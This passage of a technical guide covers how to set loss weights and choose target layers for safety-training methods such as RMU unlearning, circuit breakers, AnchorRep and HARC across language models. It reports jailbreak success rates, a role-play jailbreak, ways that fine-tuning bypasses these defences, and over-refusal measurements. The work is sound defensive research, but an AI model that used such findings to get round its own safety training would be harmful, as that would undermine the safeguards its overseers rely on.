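Any $\beta$ above 1 puts the target beyond the harmful state, whatever the model or layer. The right distance beyond it depends on how much damage to general knowledge is tolerable, so Dang and colleagues still ran a grid search over $\beta$ values of 2, 3, 5 and 10. They acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem. But one value of $\beta$ can serve for every layer, whereas $c$ needs a new search at each layer.

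The method worked at layer 7 of four models with $\beta = 5$, a retain weight of 1,200 and a learning rate of 0.00005. The questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Hazardous biology, before and after | Hazardous cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, 23.7% | 43.5%, 26.5% | 58.1%, 55.0% |
| Yi-6B | 64.8%, 26.1% | 41.1%, 25.5% | 60.0%, 56.5% |
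| Llama-3-8B | 71.2%, 29.3% | 43.9%, 26.8% | 62.0%, 60.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3%, 26.3% | 44.1%, 26.3% | 58.7%, 55.7% |

This is stronger evidence that a fixed rule transfers if the team settled on 5 before trying all four models. The choice of layer also matters, as well as length. Moving one layer further up in Yi-6B with the same $\beta$ left accuracy on the biology questions at 63.3%, almost what it had been before training.

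### The weights also depend on the data

Dang and colleagues used the same settings on Zephyr-7B to remove the ordinary academic subjects of economics, law and physics. At layer 7, accuracy on all three fell to near chance, but accuracy on the subjects the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 58.9% to 39.4%. With the hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts, the same weights had lowered general-knowledge scores by about three points.

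Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, also applied RMU to layer 7 of Zephyr-7B. They used the same learning rate and batch size for two data sets but changed $c$ and the loss weights. To remove a group of MMLU subjects, they set $c$ to 10 and the retain weight to 8 times the forget weight. To remove the dates of world events, they set $c$ to 15 and the retain weight to 4 times the forget weight.

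Both ratios are far below the 1,200 that Dang and colleagues used on the same model and layer for hazardous knowledge. The data can't explain all of that gap, because Qian and colleagues used a retain weight of only 16 or 32 against forget weights of 1, with a lower learning rate, when they trained a variant of RMU on hazardous knowledge. Some of the difference must come from the variant, the learning rate or how each team's code averages the terms.

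Reusing weights on similar data is less drastic but can still fail. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, compared seven ways of making Llama-3-8B forget memorised personal data, including RMU. They tuned each method on social security numbers and on email addresses, then reused the email settings for web addresses. All seven methods scored lower on web addresses than on emails, on a combined score out of 100 for forgetting the targets and sparing other memorised text. RMU fell from 17.5 to 13.5, and their own method from 62.4 to 44.3. Since nobody tuned the methods on web addresses, the fall could come from unsuitable settings or from harder data. RMU had the lowest score on emails even after tuning, so its small drop isn't evidence that its settings transfer well.

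### Learning the weight during training

Training can also adjust the balance between forgetting and retaining. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found that the best retain weight varied widely between models and data sets. They replaced both squared distances in RMU with cosines, which do not depend on vector length, so the target vector's scale $c$ drops out. They also updated the retain weight at each step with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that shifts a setting towards values that have scored well.

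For a separate task, making models less toxic, they kept the cosine on the retain set but changed the forget term. It squares the product of a hidden state and a "toxicity direction" at each of nine layers. The learned retain weights ended far apart:

| Model | Final retain weight |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.7 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.41 |

The largest retain weight is 190 times the smallest, although the four models are similar in size and were trained on the same task. Differences in the length of the hidden-state vectors may explain part of this spread. The forget term grows with the square of that length and the retain term doesn't, so a model with hidden states 14 times as long would need a retain weight about 190 times as large.

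Atil and colleagues score the results by multiplying forgetting by retained general knowledge, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method had the best toxicity score on all four models, though on three of them it beat the untouched model by only 0.02 or 0.03. For hazardous knowledge, it had the best score on Mistral, Qwen and Olmo, but on Llama it scored 0.00, below the untouched model's 0.29. Under this formula, that means general knowledge had dropped to about the level of guessing. A learned weight can therefore still balance the losses so badly that the model loses its general knowledge. Adaptive RMU collapsed in the same way on Mistral in their tests, although Dang and colleagues had lost only three points of MMLU accuracy with it on that model.

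Anyone copying the idea should check what the learning step minimises. Atil and colleagues describe it as adjusting the weight to lower the total loss. That total includes the weight multiplied by a retain term that is never negative, so the easiest way to lower the total is to shrink the weight, which weakens the protection the retain term is meant to provide.

### AnchorRep's settings on five models

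AnchorRep gives the fullest record of how the weights of one hidden-state method changed from model to model. Its loss has five terms:

- The repulsion term lowers the CKA between the model's hidden states on harmful prompts and another model's.
- The refusal-direction term is a cosine that turns those hidden states towards refusal.
- The preservation term is the squared distance from the original hidden states.
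- The KL term keeps next-word probabilities on safe prompts close to the original ones.
- The refusal-text term is the ordinary next-word loss on written refusals.

The weight on the preservation term was 1.0 for all five models, and the weight on the refusal direction was 0.15. The rest varied:

| Model | Repulsion | KL | Refusal text | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00005 |
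| Mistral-7B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.000075 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.0002 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.00002 |
| Phi-3-medium | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.0002 |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these values, Llama-3's refusal-direction weight (0.1 in the text) and Mistral's learning rate (0.00005 in the text), so the released configuration files are the safer guide.

Wertheizer and colleagues vary the repulsion weight by a factor of 4 across models, the KL weight by nearly as much and the learning rate by a factor of 10. This suggests that a new model needs more tuning than they claim, which is only a choice of repulsion weight. They advise starting with a repulsion weight of 1.0 and adjusting it according to how similar the two models are at the outset, but they do not yet have a rule for calculating it from that similarity.

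The constant preservation weight is a little surprising, because a squared distance should need a different weight when the hidden states have a different norm. The five models may have hidden states with similar norms at that layer, or the search may have compensated for the differences by changing the other weights.

The learning rate mattered most on Mistral. At 0.0002, which worked for Vicuna and Phi-3, the trained Mistral model garbled between 30% and 100% of its answers to benign prompts. Wertheizer and colleagues traced this to unusually large entries in the LoRA adapter. An adapter is the product of two small matrices, and one of them, B, starts at zero, so the size of its entries shows how far training has moved the model. The average entry in B reached about 0.0024 in Mistral, compared with about 0.0006 in the other models. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its original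 value brought the entries back to the usual size and ended the garbling.

B's entries also grew from 0.0006 to 0.0024 when the team changed only the source of borderline prompts. A large adapter is therefore a useful warning, but the cause isn't clear from its size alone, so the data should be checked as well as the learning rate.

Even the formula for CKA affects the balance. AnchorRep computes it on batches of four prompts, where the standard formula overstates similarity. After Llama-3-8B was retrained with a corrected formula and the same loss weights, attack success stayed at 3% or below, but refusals on OR-Bench Hard fell from 67.9% to 1.6% and the garble rate rose from 0% to 6.1%. Batch size had a less consistent effect. Increasing it from 4 prompts to 16 lowered the chat score from 6.64 to 6.10 under one set of loss weights and raised it from 6.47 to 6.64 under another.

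### Changing one weight at a time

Wertheizer and colleagues took their Mistral recipe and changed one loss weight at a time to see how much room there is around a good setting. They tried four new values for each of the five weights: zero, two below the chosen value and one above it. They would accept changes of up to 8 percentage points in refusals on each of OR-Bench Hard and XSTest, a change of up to 0.5 points out of 10 in the chat score, and a garble rate of up to 4%.

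All 20 changed settings broke at least one limit. Most failed on over-refusal, as the changes in OR-Bench refusals show (in percentage points, against the undefended model; the chosen recipe scored +4.4 in this test):

| Weight changed | Set to zero | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsion | +32.4 | +50.9 | +49.0 |
| Refusal direction | +30.4 | +57.4 | +63.4 |
| Preservation | +56.8 | +14.9 | +54.8 |
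| Refusal text | +4.7 | +14.4 | +37.3 |
| KL | +77.9 | +56.2 | +42.2 |

The undefended model refused 22.1% of these prompts, while the model trained without the KL term refused all of them. Without the refusal-text term, 17.7% of the trained model's answers were garbled, although its results in the table look harmless.

Attack success rates would have shown almost none of this. They were at most 6% in all 20 runs, compared with 77% for attacks built on the undefended Mistral itself and about 34% for attacks built on most other models.

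In the grid, the rows for refusal-direction weights of 0.04 and 0.30 are identical in every column, including the similarity scores to two decimal places. One is presumably a mistaken copy of the other. If the 0.30 row is the wrong one, there is no evidence about the effect of raising this weight, which the paper says causes over-refusal.

Some of the differences between settings may also be due to chance. As the refusal-text weight rises from 0 through 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 to 0.08, the change in refusals goes from +4.7 to +30.6, +14.4, +4.4 and +37.3. A smooth effect of the weight would be unlikely to produce such an uneven pattern. Each setting had one training run, and the chosen recipe was the best found in a long search, so some of its lead may be luck. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained the chosen recipe on four different draws of harmful prompts, but for those runs they report only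 attack success, which barely changed across the grid.

Changing one weight at a time also can't show how the weights interact. In another Mistral run, the team set both the KL and refusal-text weights to zero and lowered the repulsion weight to 0.3. Refusals on OR-Bench were 6.7%, compared with 100% when only the KL term was removed, but MMLU accuracy fell from 62.5% to 41.2%.

### Safety Anchor's wider range

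*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports a far less sensitive method for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on data that may contain harmful examples. During fine-tuning, the method adds one term to the loss, a weight $\lambda$ times the squared distance between the final hidden states of the fine-tuned and original models on eight harmful prompts.

Lu and colleagues tried six values of the regulariser's weight, $\lambda$, on Llama-3.1-8B while training it on a sentiment-classification task in which 10% of the examples were harmful. With $\lambda = 0$, a moderation model judged 67.8% of the answers to harmful questions to be harmful. This share was 5.8% at a weight of 50, 7.2% at 100 and 4.1% at 200. Accuracy on the sentiment task was 94.6% at 0, 94.2% at 50 and 92.9% at 200. A weight of 5 was too weak. Lu and colleagues describe weights from 10 to 100 as workable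 and use 50 by default. They also report that fewer than 10% of answers were judged harmful on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B.

The contrast with AnchorRep probably has several causes. Safety Anchor trains the model to stay as it was on a few prompts, so the original model already meets the objective perfectly, whereas AnchorRep has to move hidden states somewhere new without disturbing nearby ones. Lu and colleagues also apply their loss to the vector that enters the output layer. In these model families, that vector has normally just been normalised, which keeps its length in a similar range and removes much of the scale problem.

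The two teams also measured different things. Sentiment accuracy wouldn't show whether a model had started refusing safe but sensitive requests, and the sweep includes no figures for over-refusal or garbled output. AnchorRep would also appear to have a wide workable range if it were judged by attack success alone.

### An order of work for a new model

None of these teams has tested the following steps as a complete procedure, but each step addresses a failure described above.

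1. **Measure hidden-state length.** Run the original model and the new one on the same few hundred harmful and retain examples. Record the median length at the target layer, using only the token positions that enter the loss. A median is safer than an average because a few tokens, often the first in the text, can have far longer hidden states than the rest.

2. **Rescale the weights.** Let $r$ be the new length divided by the old one. If the change term is a cosine, divide the weight on a distance by $r$ and the weight on a squared distance by $r^2$. Multiply Euclidean margins by $r$, and set RMU's $c$ as a multiple of the new length. Then train for a few dozen steps and compare the gradients of the separate terms with those in the original model. At the very first step the comparison fails, because the retain states have not moved yet and their term has no gradient.

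3. **Find the learning rate with short trials.** Try a quarter of the published rate, the published rate and four times that rate before touching the loss weights again, since a bad learning rate can make good weights look wrong. A wider search may be necessary: when Rosati and colleagues moved RepNoise to five other models, the best rate was 50 times the original.

4. **Watch the adapter and the garble rate during each trial.** Wertheizer and colleagues suggest keeping the average entry of B below 0.001. Their figure comes from adapters of rank 32 trained for 200 to 600 steps, so another configuration needs its own baseline from a model on which the recipe works. Check the garble rate on borderline prompts at intervals, and stop the run if it climbs.

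5. **Adjust the main change weight, then the KL weight.** Factors of two are a sensible step, given how much halving or doubling did on Mistral. An AnchorRep run takes 15 to 30 minutes on one 48 GB GPU, so nine combinations fit into an afternoon. Train the best one again with at least two more random seeds, and compare over-refusal and garble rate across all three runs.

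## Choosing target layers on a new model

A target layer is harder to transfer to a new model than a loss weight, which can be rescaled. The new model may have a different number of layers, and layers at the same depth may have different functions. There are three ways to choose a target layer. The quickest is to copy the layer number. Copying the relative depth takes one multiplication. The slowest is to measure some property of every layer in the new model and choose the layer that scores best.

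### Copying the number or the relative depth

Circuit breakers compute their loss at layers 10 and 20 of a 32-layer model, which are at 31.25% and 62.5% depth. Copying the numbers and copying the depths give different layers as soon as the layer count changes:

| New model | Layers | Depth of layers 10 and 20 | Layers at 31.25% and 62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 36% and 71% | 9 and 17 or 18 |
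| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 24% and 48% | 13 and 26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 12.5% and 25% | 25 and 50 |

In Qwen, the upper target falls at layer 17.5, so layers 17 and 18 are both worth trying. In the 80-layer model, reusing the original layer numbers puts both targets at a shallower relative depth than the original lower target, which was at 31%.

Researchers often copy layer numbers between models even when the models differ in depth. Yousefpour and colleagues started RepBend's push at layer 20 on both Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48, so it covered about the last quarter of Gemma and more than half of Qwen. When Chua and colleagues tried to make circuit breakers work on Qwen-2.5-7B, they tested layers 10 and 20, then 9 and 24. Matching relative depth would put the lower target at layer 9 and the upper one at 17 or 18, but layer 24 is at 86% depth. Their results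 were weak, but they don't show whether layer 9 paired with 17 or 18 would have worked.

A copied layer number can also be off by one, because some code counts layers from 0 and some from 1. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the list of hidden states begins with the token embeddings, so entry 16 is the output of the layer the library numbers 15. The Llama-3 results below show that an error of one layer can ruin a run.

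Copying relative depth assumes that a deeper model spreads the same stages of processing over more layers. AnchorRep partly tests this. It always targets 50% depth, which is layer 16 in three 32-layer models and layer 20 in two 40-layer models. Copying layer 16 to the 40-layer Phi-3-medium would have put the target at 40% depth. Wertheizer and colleagues trained Phi-3 at layers 15 and 18, on either side of that point, and it garbled about 35% of its answers on OR-Bench Hard both times, compared with none at layer 20. On Qwen-1.5-14B, which also has 40 layers, training at layers 15 and 18 raised over-refusal by only a few points compared with layer 20. Copying relative depth was therefore clearly safer than copying the layer number for Phi-3, at least with these loss weights, but made little difference for Qwen.

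### AnchorRep's sweep of five models

These figures come from a sweep in which Wertheizer and colleagues trained each of their five models eight times, moving the target layer from 25% to 62.5% depth and keeping the other settings fixed. The three hidden-state terms (repulsion, refusal direction and preservation) moved together with the target layer.

Each run has three reported attack success rates, one each for attacks built on the model itself, on the anchor (the other model that AnchorRep pushes away from) and on further models. The table gives the highest.

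| Depth | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen-1.5-14B | Phi-3-medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 2% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 37.5% | 6% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 44–45% | 3% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 47% | 22% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 53% | 5% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| 55–56% | 25% | 1% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 62.5% | 20% | 3% | 13% | 3% | 1% |

Llama-3 is by far the most sensitive to the choice of target layer. The three rates were 21%, 22% and 13% with the target at layer 15, but 1%, 0% and 2% at layer 16. The undefended Llama-3 gave harmful answers to only about 2.5% of transferred attacks, so training at layer 15 left it less safe than no training, as did training at layers 18 and 20.

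On Qwen-1.5-14B, no rate rose above 3% at any depth. In a separate test with full access to the model's weights, training at 50% depth cut attack success by 32 percentage points, so the model was not simply hard to attack. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that Qwen spreads its safety features over about seven layers. Phi-3 is just as large and has as many layers. Its attack rates look excellent throughout the table, but it garbled between 4.7% and 48.1% of its OR-Bench answers at every depth except 50%.

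On Mistral, over-refusal on OR-Bench rose by 50 points or more at target depths of 25%, 47% and 56%, while attack success stayed at 3% or below.

Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that the middle layer is the best place to intervene. They argue that a loss on shallow layers disturbs general language processing, and that a loss on deep layers comes too late to stop an attack. The claim about deep layers fits Llama-3 and Vicuna, where training at 62.5% depth left attack rates of up to 20% and 13%, respectively. It doesn't fit the other three models, which resisted attacks just as well with a deep target.

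### How well the sweep supports 50% depth

The paper sets three limits for an acceptable result: at most 2% attack success, no garbled answers, and at most 8 points of extra refusals on OR-Bench. Four of the five runs at 50% depth meet all three, and the fifth, Llama-3, fails only because it garbled 0.8% of its answers. None of the 35 runs at other depths meets all three. If the limit on garbled answers is relaxed to 1%, all five runs at 50% pass, but so do Mistral at 37.5% and Qwen at 47.5% and 55%.

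Mistral looks slightly better at 37.5% than at 50%. At 37.5%, no attack succeeded, about one answer in a thousand was garbled, and refusals fell by 1.6 points, whereas at 50% they rose by 4.4. The chat score was a little lower at 37.5%. However, the 37.5% and 62.5% rows have identical figures for over-refusal, chat quality and garbling, so one row's figures may have been copied from the other by mistake.

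The Llama-3 results have a similar problem. At 44%, 47% and 53% depth, the refusal rate, chat score and garble rate exactly match those of three runs from another experiment. That experiment kept the target at layer 16 and changed only the position of the LoRA adapters. The attack rates differ, so they may be sound, but the side effects at those depths need to be measured again.

A bigger difficulty is that the team had tuned the other settings with the target layer at 50% depth. A layer at 40% might need a smaller repulsion weight or a lower learning rate, but this sweep tried neither. This could matter a lot for Phi-3, which was trained at a learning rate of 0.0002. Mistral gave garbled answers when trained at the same rate, and the team fixed this by lowering it. Nobody has tried a lower rate at Phi-3's other depths.

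An older sweep on Mistral shows directly that a layer's effect depends on the loss weights. Compared with the final settings, the sweep used a different anchor, a refusal-direction weight about five times as large and a KL weight about a fifth as large. Mistral garbled 53% of benign answers with the target at layer 14 and 97% at layer 15. Under the final settings it garbled none at either layer but refused too much. This counts against Wertheizer and colleagues' description of these layers as a critical boundary between safety processing and content formation, because a fixed boundary wouldn't disappear when the loss weights change.

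The best evidence for layer 16 is that it avoided serious garbling under both sets of weights. The older sweep is less helpful on attacks. At 50% depth, it lists attack success only as "varies", without a number. At every other depth, it lists attack success as unchanged or slightly higher, which is hard to reconcile with a model that garbles 97% of its answers.

Chance also affects the results, since each row is one training run with one random seed. The main Llama-3 run and the sweep's run both targeted layer 16, yet refusals on OR-Bench fell by 7.7 points in one and 27.5 in the other. Mistral's refusals vary erratically from one depth to the next, which looks more like unstable training than a smooth effect of depth.

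The sweep therefore makes 50% depth a sensible first guess for AnchorRep. It doesn't show that 50% would still perform best if each depth were tuned separately, and it covers only models with 32 or 40 layers.

### Several target layers, and where the adapters go

Wertheizer and colleagues also spread the repulsion over two or three layers of Mistral, using the older settings. None of these runs reduced attack success, and all lowered the chat score, by 0.15 to 2.96 points out of 10. A single target at layer 16 reduced attack success by 22 points and left the chat score about the same. The researchers suspect that the repulsion at each layer was too weak in the multi-layer runs, but raising its weight from 1.0 to 1.5 to compensate increased garbling from 9% to 39%. Other losses work well at several layers, including circuit breakers at two and HARC at four, so these results don't show that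 a single target is better in general.

Adapter positions are chosen separately from target layers, but they should move with the targets. A loss on the hidden state at layer 16 can't directly change weights above that layer. If a recipe puts targets at layers 10 and 20 and adapters in layers 0 to 20, the version for an 80-layer model needs targets at layers 25 and 50 and adapters up to layer 50.

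Restricting adapters to a few layers can cause a failure that looks like a bad choice of target layer. With Llama-3's target at layer 16 and rank-32 adapters only in layers 14 to 18, attack success rates were 20%, 22% and 12%, similar to the failure at layer 15. The cause seems to have been too few trainable weights. With rank-128 adapters in layers 12 to 19, which have as many trainable weights as rank-32 adapters in all 32 layers, only 0.3% of transferred attacks succeeded.

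### HARC's layer score

HARC chooses its layers by measurement. Because its loss links harm to refusal, Chua and colleagues look for layers where the two are still separate. They compute four directions at each layer:

- $v_{\text{harm}}$ is the average hidden state on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, at the last token of the user's request.
- $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference at the chat-template token just after the request, where the model is about to answer.
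- $v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}}$ compares harmful answers with benign answers, averaged over their first 32 tokens.
- $v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}}$ compares refusals with harmful answers over the same tokens.

The score multiplies four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}(\ell) = \sigma_p \cdot \sigma_r \cdot c_h \cdot c_r$$

$$\sigma_p = 1 - \lvert\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{ref}})\rvert, \qquad \sigma_r = 1 - \lvert\cos(v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}}, v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}})\rvert$$

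$$c_h = \lvert\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}})\rvert, \qquad c_r = \lvert\cos(v_{\text{ref}}, v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}})\rvert$$

$\sigma_p$ is high when the harm and refusal directions differ in the prompt, and $\sigma_r$ is high when they differ in the answer. $c_h$ is high when the harm direction is similar in the prompt and the answer, and $c_r$ is high when the refusal direction is similar in both. Because the score is a product, one factor near zero rules out a layer however high the others are.

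In Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 27 scores more than twice as high as layer 12, even though harm and refusal are less separate there, because its prompt and answer directions agree better. These scores leave out $\sigma_p$, which stays fairly close to 1 through most of this model. At layer 12, the cosine between harm and refusal in the answer is 0.42, and the cosine between the prompt and answer directions is only 0.19 for harm and 0.10 for refusal, so the score is $0.58 \times 0.19 \times 0.10 \approx 0.011$. At layer 27, the same cosines are 0.69, 0.31 and 0.30, so the score is $0.31 \times 0.31 \times 0.30 \approx 0.029$.

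The rule considers only layers from 4 up to four below the total. This range is 4 to 28 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4 to 24 on Qwen, so layer 27 of Qwen is not eligible. The chosen layers were 25 to 28 on Llama and 21 to 24 on Qwen, the four highest eligible layers on each model. The upper limit may therefore have decided the result as much as the score did, since taking the top four eligible layers without measuring anything would have given the same choice. On models this close in size, that shortcut is also hard to distinguish from copying relative depth, although the score curves of the 8B and 70B Llama models do overlap when plotted by relative depth.

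It is also unclear whether a higher score leads to better training. Chua and colleagues searched only over loss weights, so they did not compare the chosen layers with others, such as layers 14 to 17. A rule that takes the highest-scoring layers will also always return some layers, even on a model where every score is poor.

HARC also updates its choice of layers during training. It starts with two layers, grows to four over the first 1,000 steps, and repeats the scoring every 200 steps. Successful training brings harm and refusal together in the trained layers, which lowers their $\sigma_p$ and could push them out of the set. In these runs, the set settled after about 1,000 steps. On a new model, it would be sensible to log the chosen layers at each scoring and check that they settle too.

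A simpler criterion would be to train the layers where a request's harmfulness is easiest to detect. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) trained a linear classifier on each layer's hidden states to predict harmful responses before the model had written anything. In both early and final layers, the classifier ranked a harmful example above a harmless one about 90% of the time. The most informative layers differed between model families and sizes, so the paper pooled the scores from all layers instead of choosing one. It uses the result to set the strength of a penalty on output probabilities, not to choose layers for a hidden-state loss. If harm can be detected in almost every layer, this criterion isn't enough on its own to choose where to train.

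### Safety Anchor and the final layer

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with Safety Anchor's loss at every second layer in turn. Without the loss, 67.8% of the model's answers to harmful questions were harmful after fine-tuning. With the loss at layer 2, the share was 76.8%. It declined gradually to 55.9% at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8% at layer 32.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning continues in the layers above the constraint. If the loss holds layer 16 in place, the 16 layers above it can still learn to turn the same hidden state into a harmful answer. Only a fixed conversion into next-token scores comes after the last layer. The result at layer 30 suggests that two free layers are enough to get round the constraint.

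Differences in hidden-state length may have exaggerated the contrast. The loss is a squared distance, and hidden states usually grow longer with depth, as Dang and colleagues found in Zephyr-7B. If Lu and colleagues kept the loss weight at its default of 50 throughout, the constraint was much weaker at layer 2 than at layer 32. But a weak constraint can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained the model on harmful examples while penalising drift in its internal states. The share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59% between steps 120 and 480, even though the drift hardly changed.

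This bypass requires training the model with the loss applied. Someone writing a jailbreak prompt can't change the later layers, so the result doesn't count against AnchorRep's use of a middle layer. Lu and colleagues say their method doesn't directly address such prompts. The result also doesn't settle which layers RepNoise should target, because an attacker in that setting would leave out any protective term.

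### Choosing the layer and the strength together

Latent adversarial training requires a choice of layer and radius $\epsilon$, the limit on the disturbance to the hidden states. If hidden states have length 10 at layer 8 and length 50 at layer 24, a radius of 2 allows a disturbance of up to 20% at layer 8 and 4% at layer 24. A sweep over layers at a fixed radius therefore also changes the relative strength of the disturbance. Similarly, a layer and radius that work on one model may fail on another because the hidden states differ in length. It is better to set $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the typical hidden-state length at each layer and try several fractions.

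He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, note that earlier work of this kind mostly chose the layer by trial and error. Their defence trains a small correction to the hidden states at one layer. In language models used as classifiers, under attacks that add tokens to the end of the input, it worked in early or middle layers but was generally ineffective in late ones.

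Correcting only the last token failed, because attention in the next layer brings in the disturbance from the tokens just before it. Correcting a window of tokens at the end of the input worked much better.

A steering method shows how much the best layer can depend on strength. Steering leaves the model's weights alone and edits its hidden states as it answers. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested one called Flow, in which a small network moves the hidden state at one layer from where unsafe answers tend to lie towards where safe ones do. A setting $T$ controls how far. On Llama-3.1-8B, where attacks succeeded about 39% of the time without steering, they found these success rates:

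| Layer (of 32) | $T = 0.7$ | $T = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26.6% | 47.4% |
| 12 | 35.4% | 39.2% |
| 16 | 35.6% | 34.0% |
| 20 | 36.2% | 32.2% |
| 24 | 40.0% | 36.4% |
| 28 | 39.0% | 37.4% |

Layer 8 was the best choice at the lower strength and the worst at the higher one. The best layer also varied between models. At $T = 0.7$ it was at 25% depth on Llama, 43% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 65% on Qwen2.5-14B, although the 14B sweep didn't include layers below 50% depth. On the 14B model, steering at layer 24, at 50% depth, raised attack success from 32.0% to 37.6%.

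### Why the recommended layers disagree

Differences between models can't explain all of the disagreement. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are close relatives with 32 layers each, and four losses use quite different layers on them:

| Method | Target layers | Tokens in the loss | What it defends against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 10 and 20 | The whole harmful exchange | Jailbreak prompts and prefilled answers |
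| AnchorRep | 16 | The last token of the prompt | Attacks built on other models |
| HARC | 25 to 28 | Two prompt tokens and the first 32 answer tokens | Jailbreak prompts |
| Safety Anchor | 32 | The last token of the prompt | Fine-tuning on harmful examples |

Nobody has run these losses at each other's layers, so some may work at more layers than the table suggests. But there are good reasons to expect the best layer to depend on the loss. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and nearly orthogonal around layer 27. HARC needs the late layers because it links the two directions, and at layer 12 they are already similar. A loss that pulls harmful prompts towards refusal might do better where the directions already agree. The same similarity measurement could then be a reason to choose late layers for HARC and earlier layers for the other loss.

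A layer chosen from prompt tokens may be a poor choice for a loss on answer tokens, because the same layer holds different information at different tokens. Chua and colleagues found that some jailbreaks hide the harm in the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, but that it reappears once the answer is under way.

The threat matters when choosing a target layer because, as Lu and colleagues explain, the layers above the target can learn to bypass it only if someone keeps training them. A recommendation such as "use the middle layer" is incomplete unless it states the loss, the tokens and the attack it was tested on.

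### A layer that looked better until fine-tuning

Guan and colleagues first chose layer 16 for Flow on Llama-3.1-8B after quickly comparing four layers between roughly 50% and 90% depth. When a wider sweep favoured layer 8, they retrained Flow there on the full data. Layer 8 again looked better at first. AIM, a role-play jailbreak, succeeded 7.7% of the time with Flow at layer 8 and 15.3% at layer 16, and over-refusal was also lower at layer 8.

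They then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 harmless instruction-and-answer examples from Alpaca-Cleaned and applied the same steering again without refitting it. These are the success rates for AIM:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16.6% | 39.3% |
| Flow at layer 16 | 15.3% | 9.9% |
| Flow at layer 8 | 7.7% | 71.2% |

After an ordinary, harmless update, steering at the layer that had looked best was much worse than no steering. Against a second attack, which tells the model not to use refusal phrases, success rose by 24.3 points at layer 8 and 11.5 points at layer 16.

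One possible reason is that 24 layers lie above layer 8 and only 16 above layer 16, so with layer 8, fine-tuning had more layers in which to change how the model responds to the edited hidden state. Two layers on one model, with one run each, can't establish that. A middle layer isn't always safe either. On Qwen2.5-14B, at the layer chosen for that model, AIM's success rate with Flow rose from 11.8% to 92.7%, almost as high as with no steering.

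Flow isn't a training loss, but trained defences can also weaken. Chua and colleagues found that an attacker with access to the weights could undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples. They blame the narrowness of HARC's change, but didn't test whether targeting other layers would make it harder to undo.

### A selection procedure

The steps below combine these findings. Nobody has tested them together.

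1. Write down how the original code counts layers, which tokens enter the loss and which attack the method should stop. If the new use differs in tokens or threat, treat the published layer as a weak guess.

2. Draw up a shortlist. Include the layer at the original relative depth, its two neighbours, and the layer with the original number if that is different. If the method has its own layer score, add the layers it selects and check whether they sit at the edge of the allowed range. For circuit breakers on a 28-layer model, a reasonable shortlist of pairs is 9 and 17, 9 and 18, and 10 and 20.

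3. Adjust the other settings for each candidate. Rescale them to the hidden-state length at that layer and run a short learning-rate trial, as for any new model. Otherwise the comparison will favour whichever layer the settings came from. Move the adapters along with the target.

4. Train each candidate and compare it with the untouched model on attack success, over-refusal and garble rate. Repeat the best two or three with another random seed. If two candidates are close, take the one whose neighbours also work, because it leaves more room for small errors in the other settings.

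5. Fine-tune the finalists, and the untouched model, on harmless data similar to what later users are likely to train on. Then repeat all three measurements with prompts that played no part in the earlier steps. If anyone will update the model after release, choose the layer by these results, even if another layer looked better before.

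## Applying a recipe to a different model family

Several teams have retrained published methods on other model families, usually as baselines for their own method. In these comparisons, circuit breakers and RepBend each work well in one paper and badly in another, sometimes on the same model. A failure on a new family may therefore come from the family or from how the team adapted the recipe.

### Circuit breakers on Llama and Qwen

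Chua and colleagues trained HARC and several rival methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives average scores over four attacks, on the judge's 0-to-1 scale, and refusals of safe XSTest prompts.

| Training | Llama: attack score | Llama: refusals | Qwen: attack score | Qwen: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
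| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

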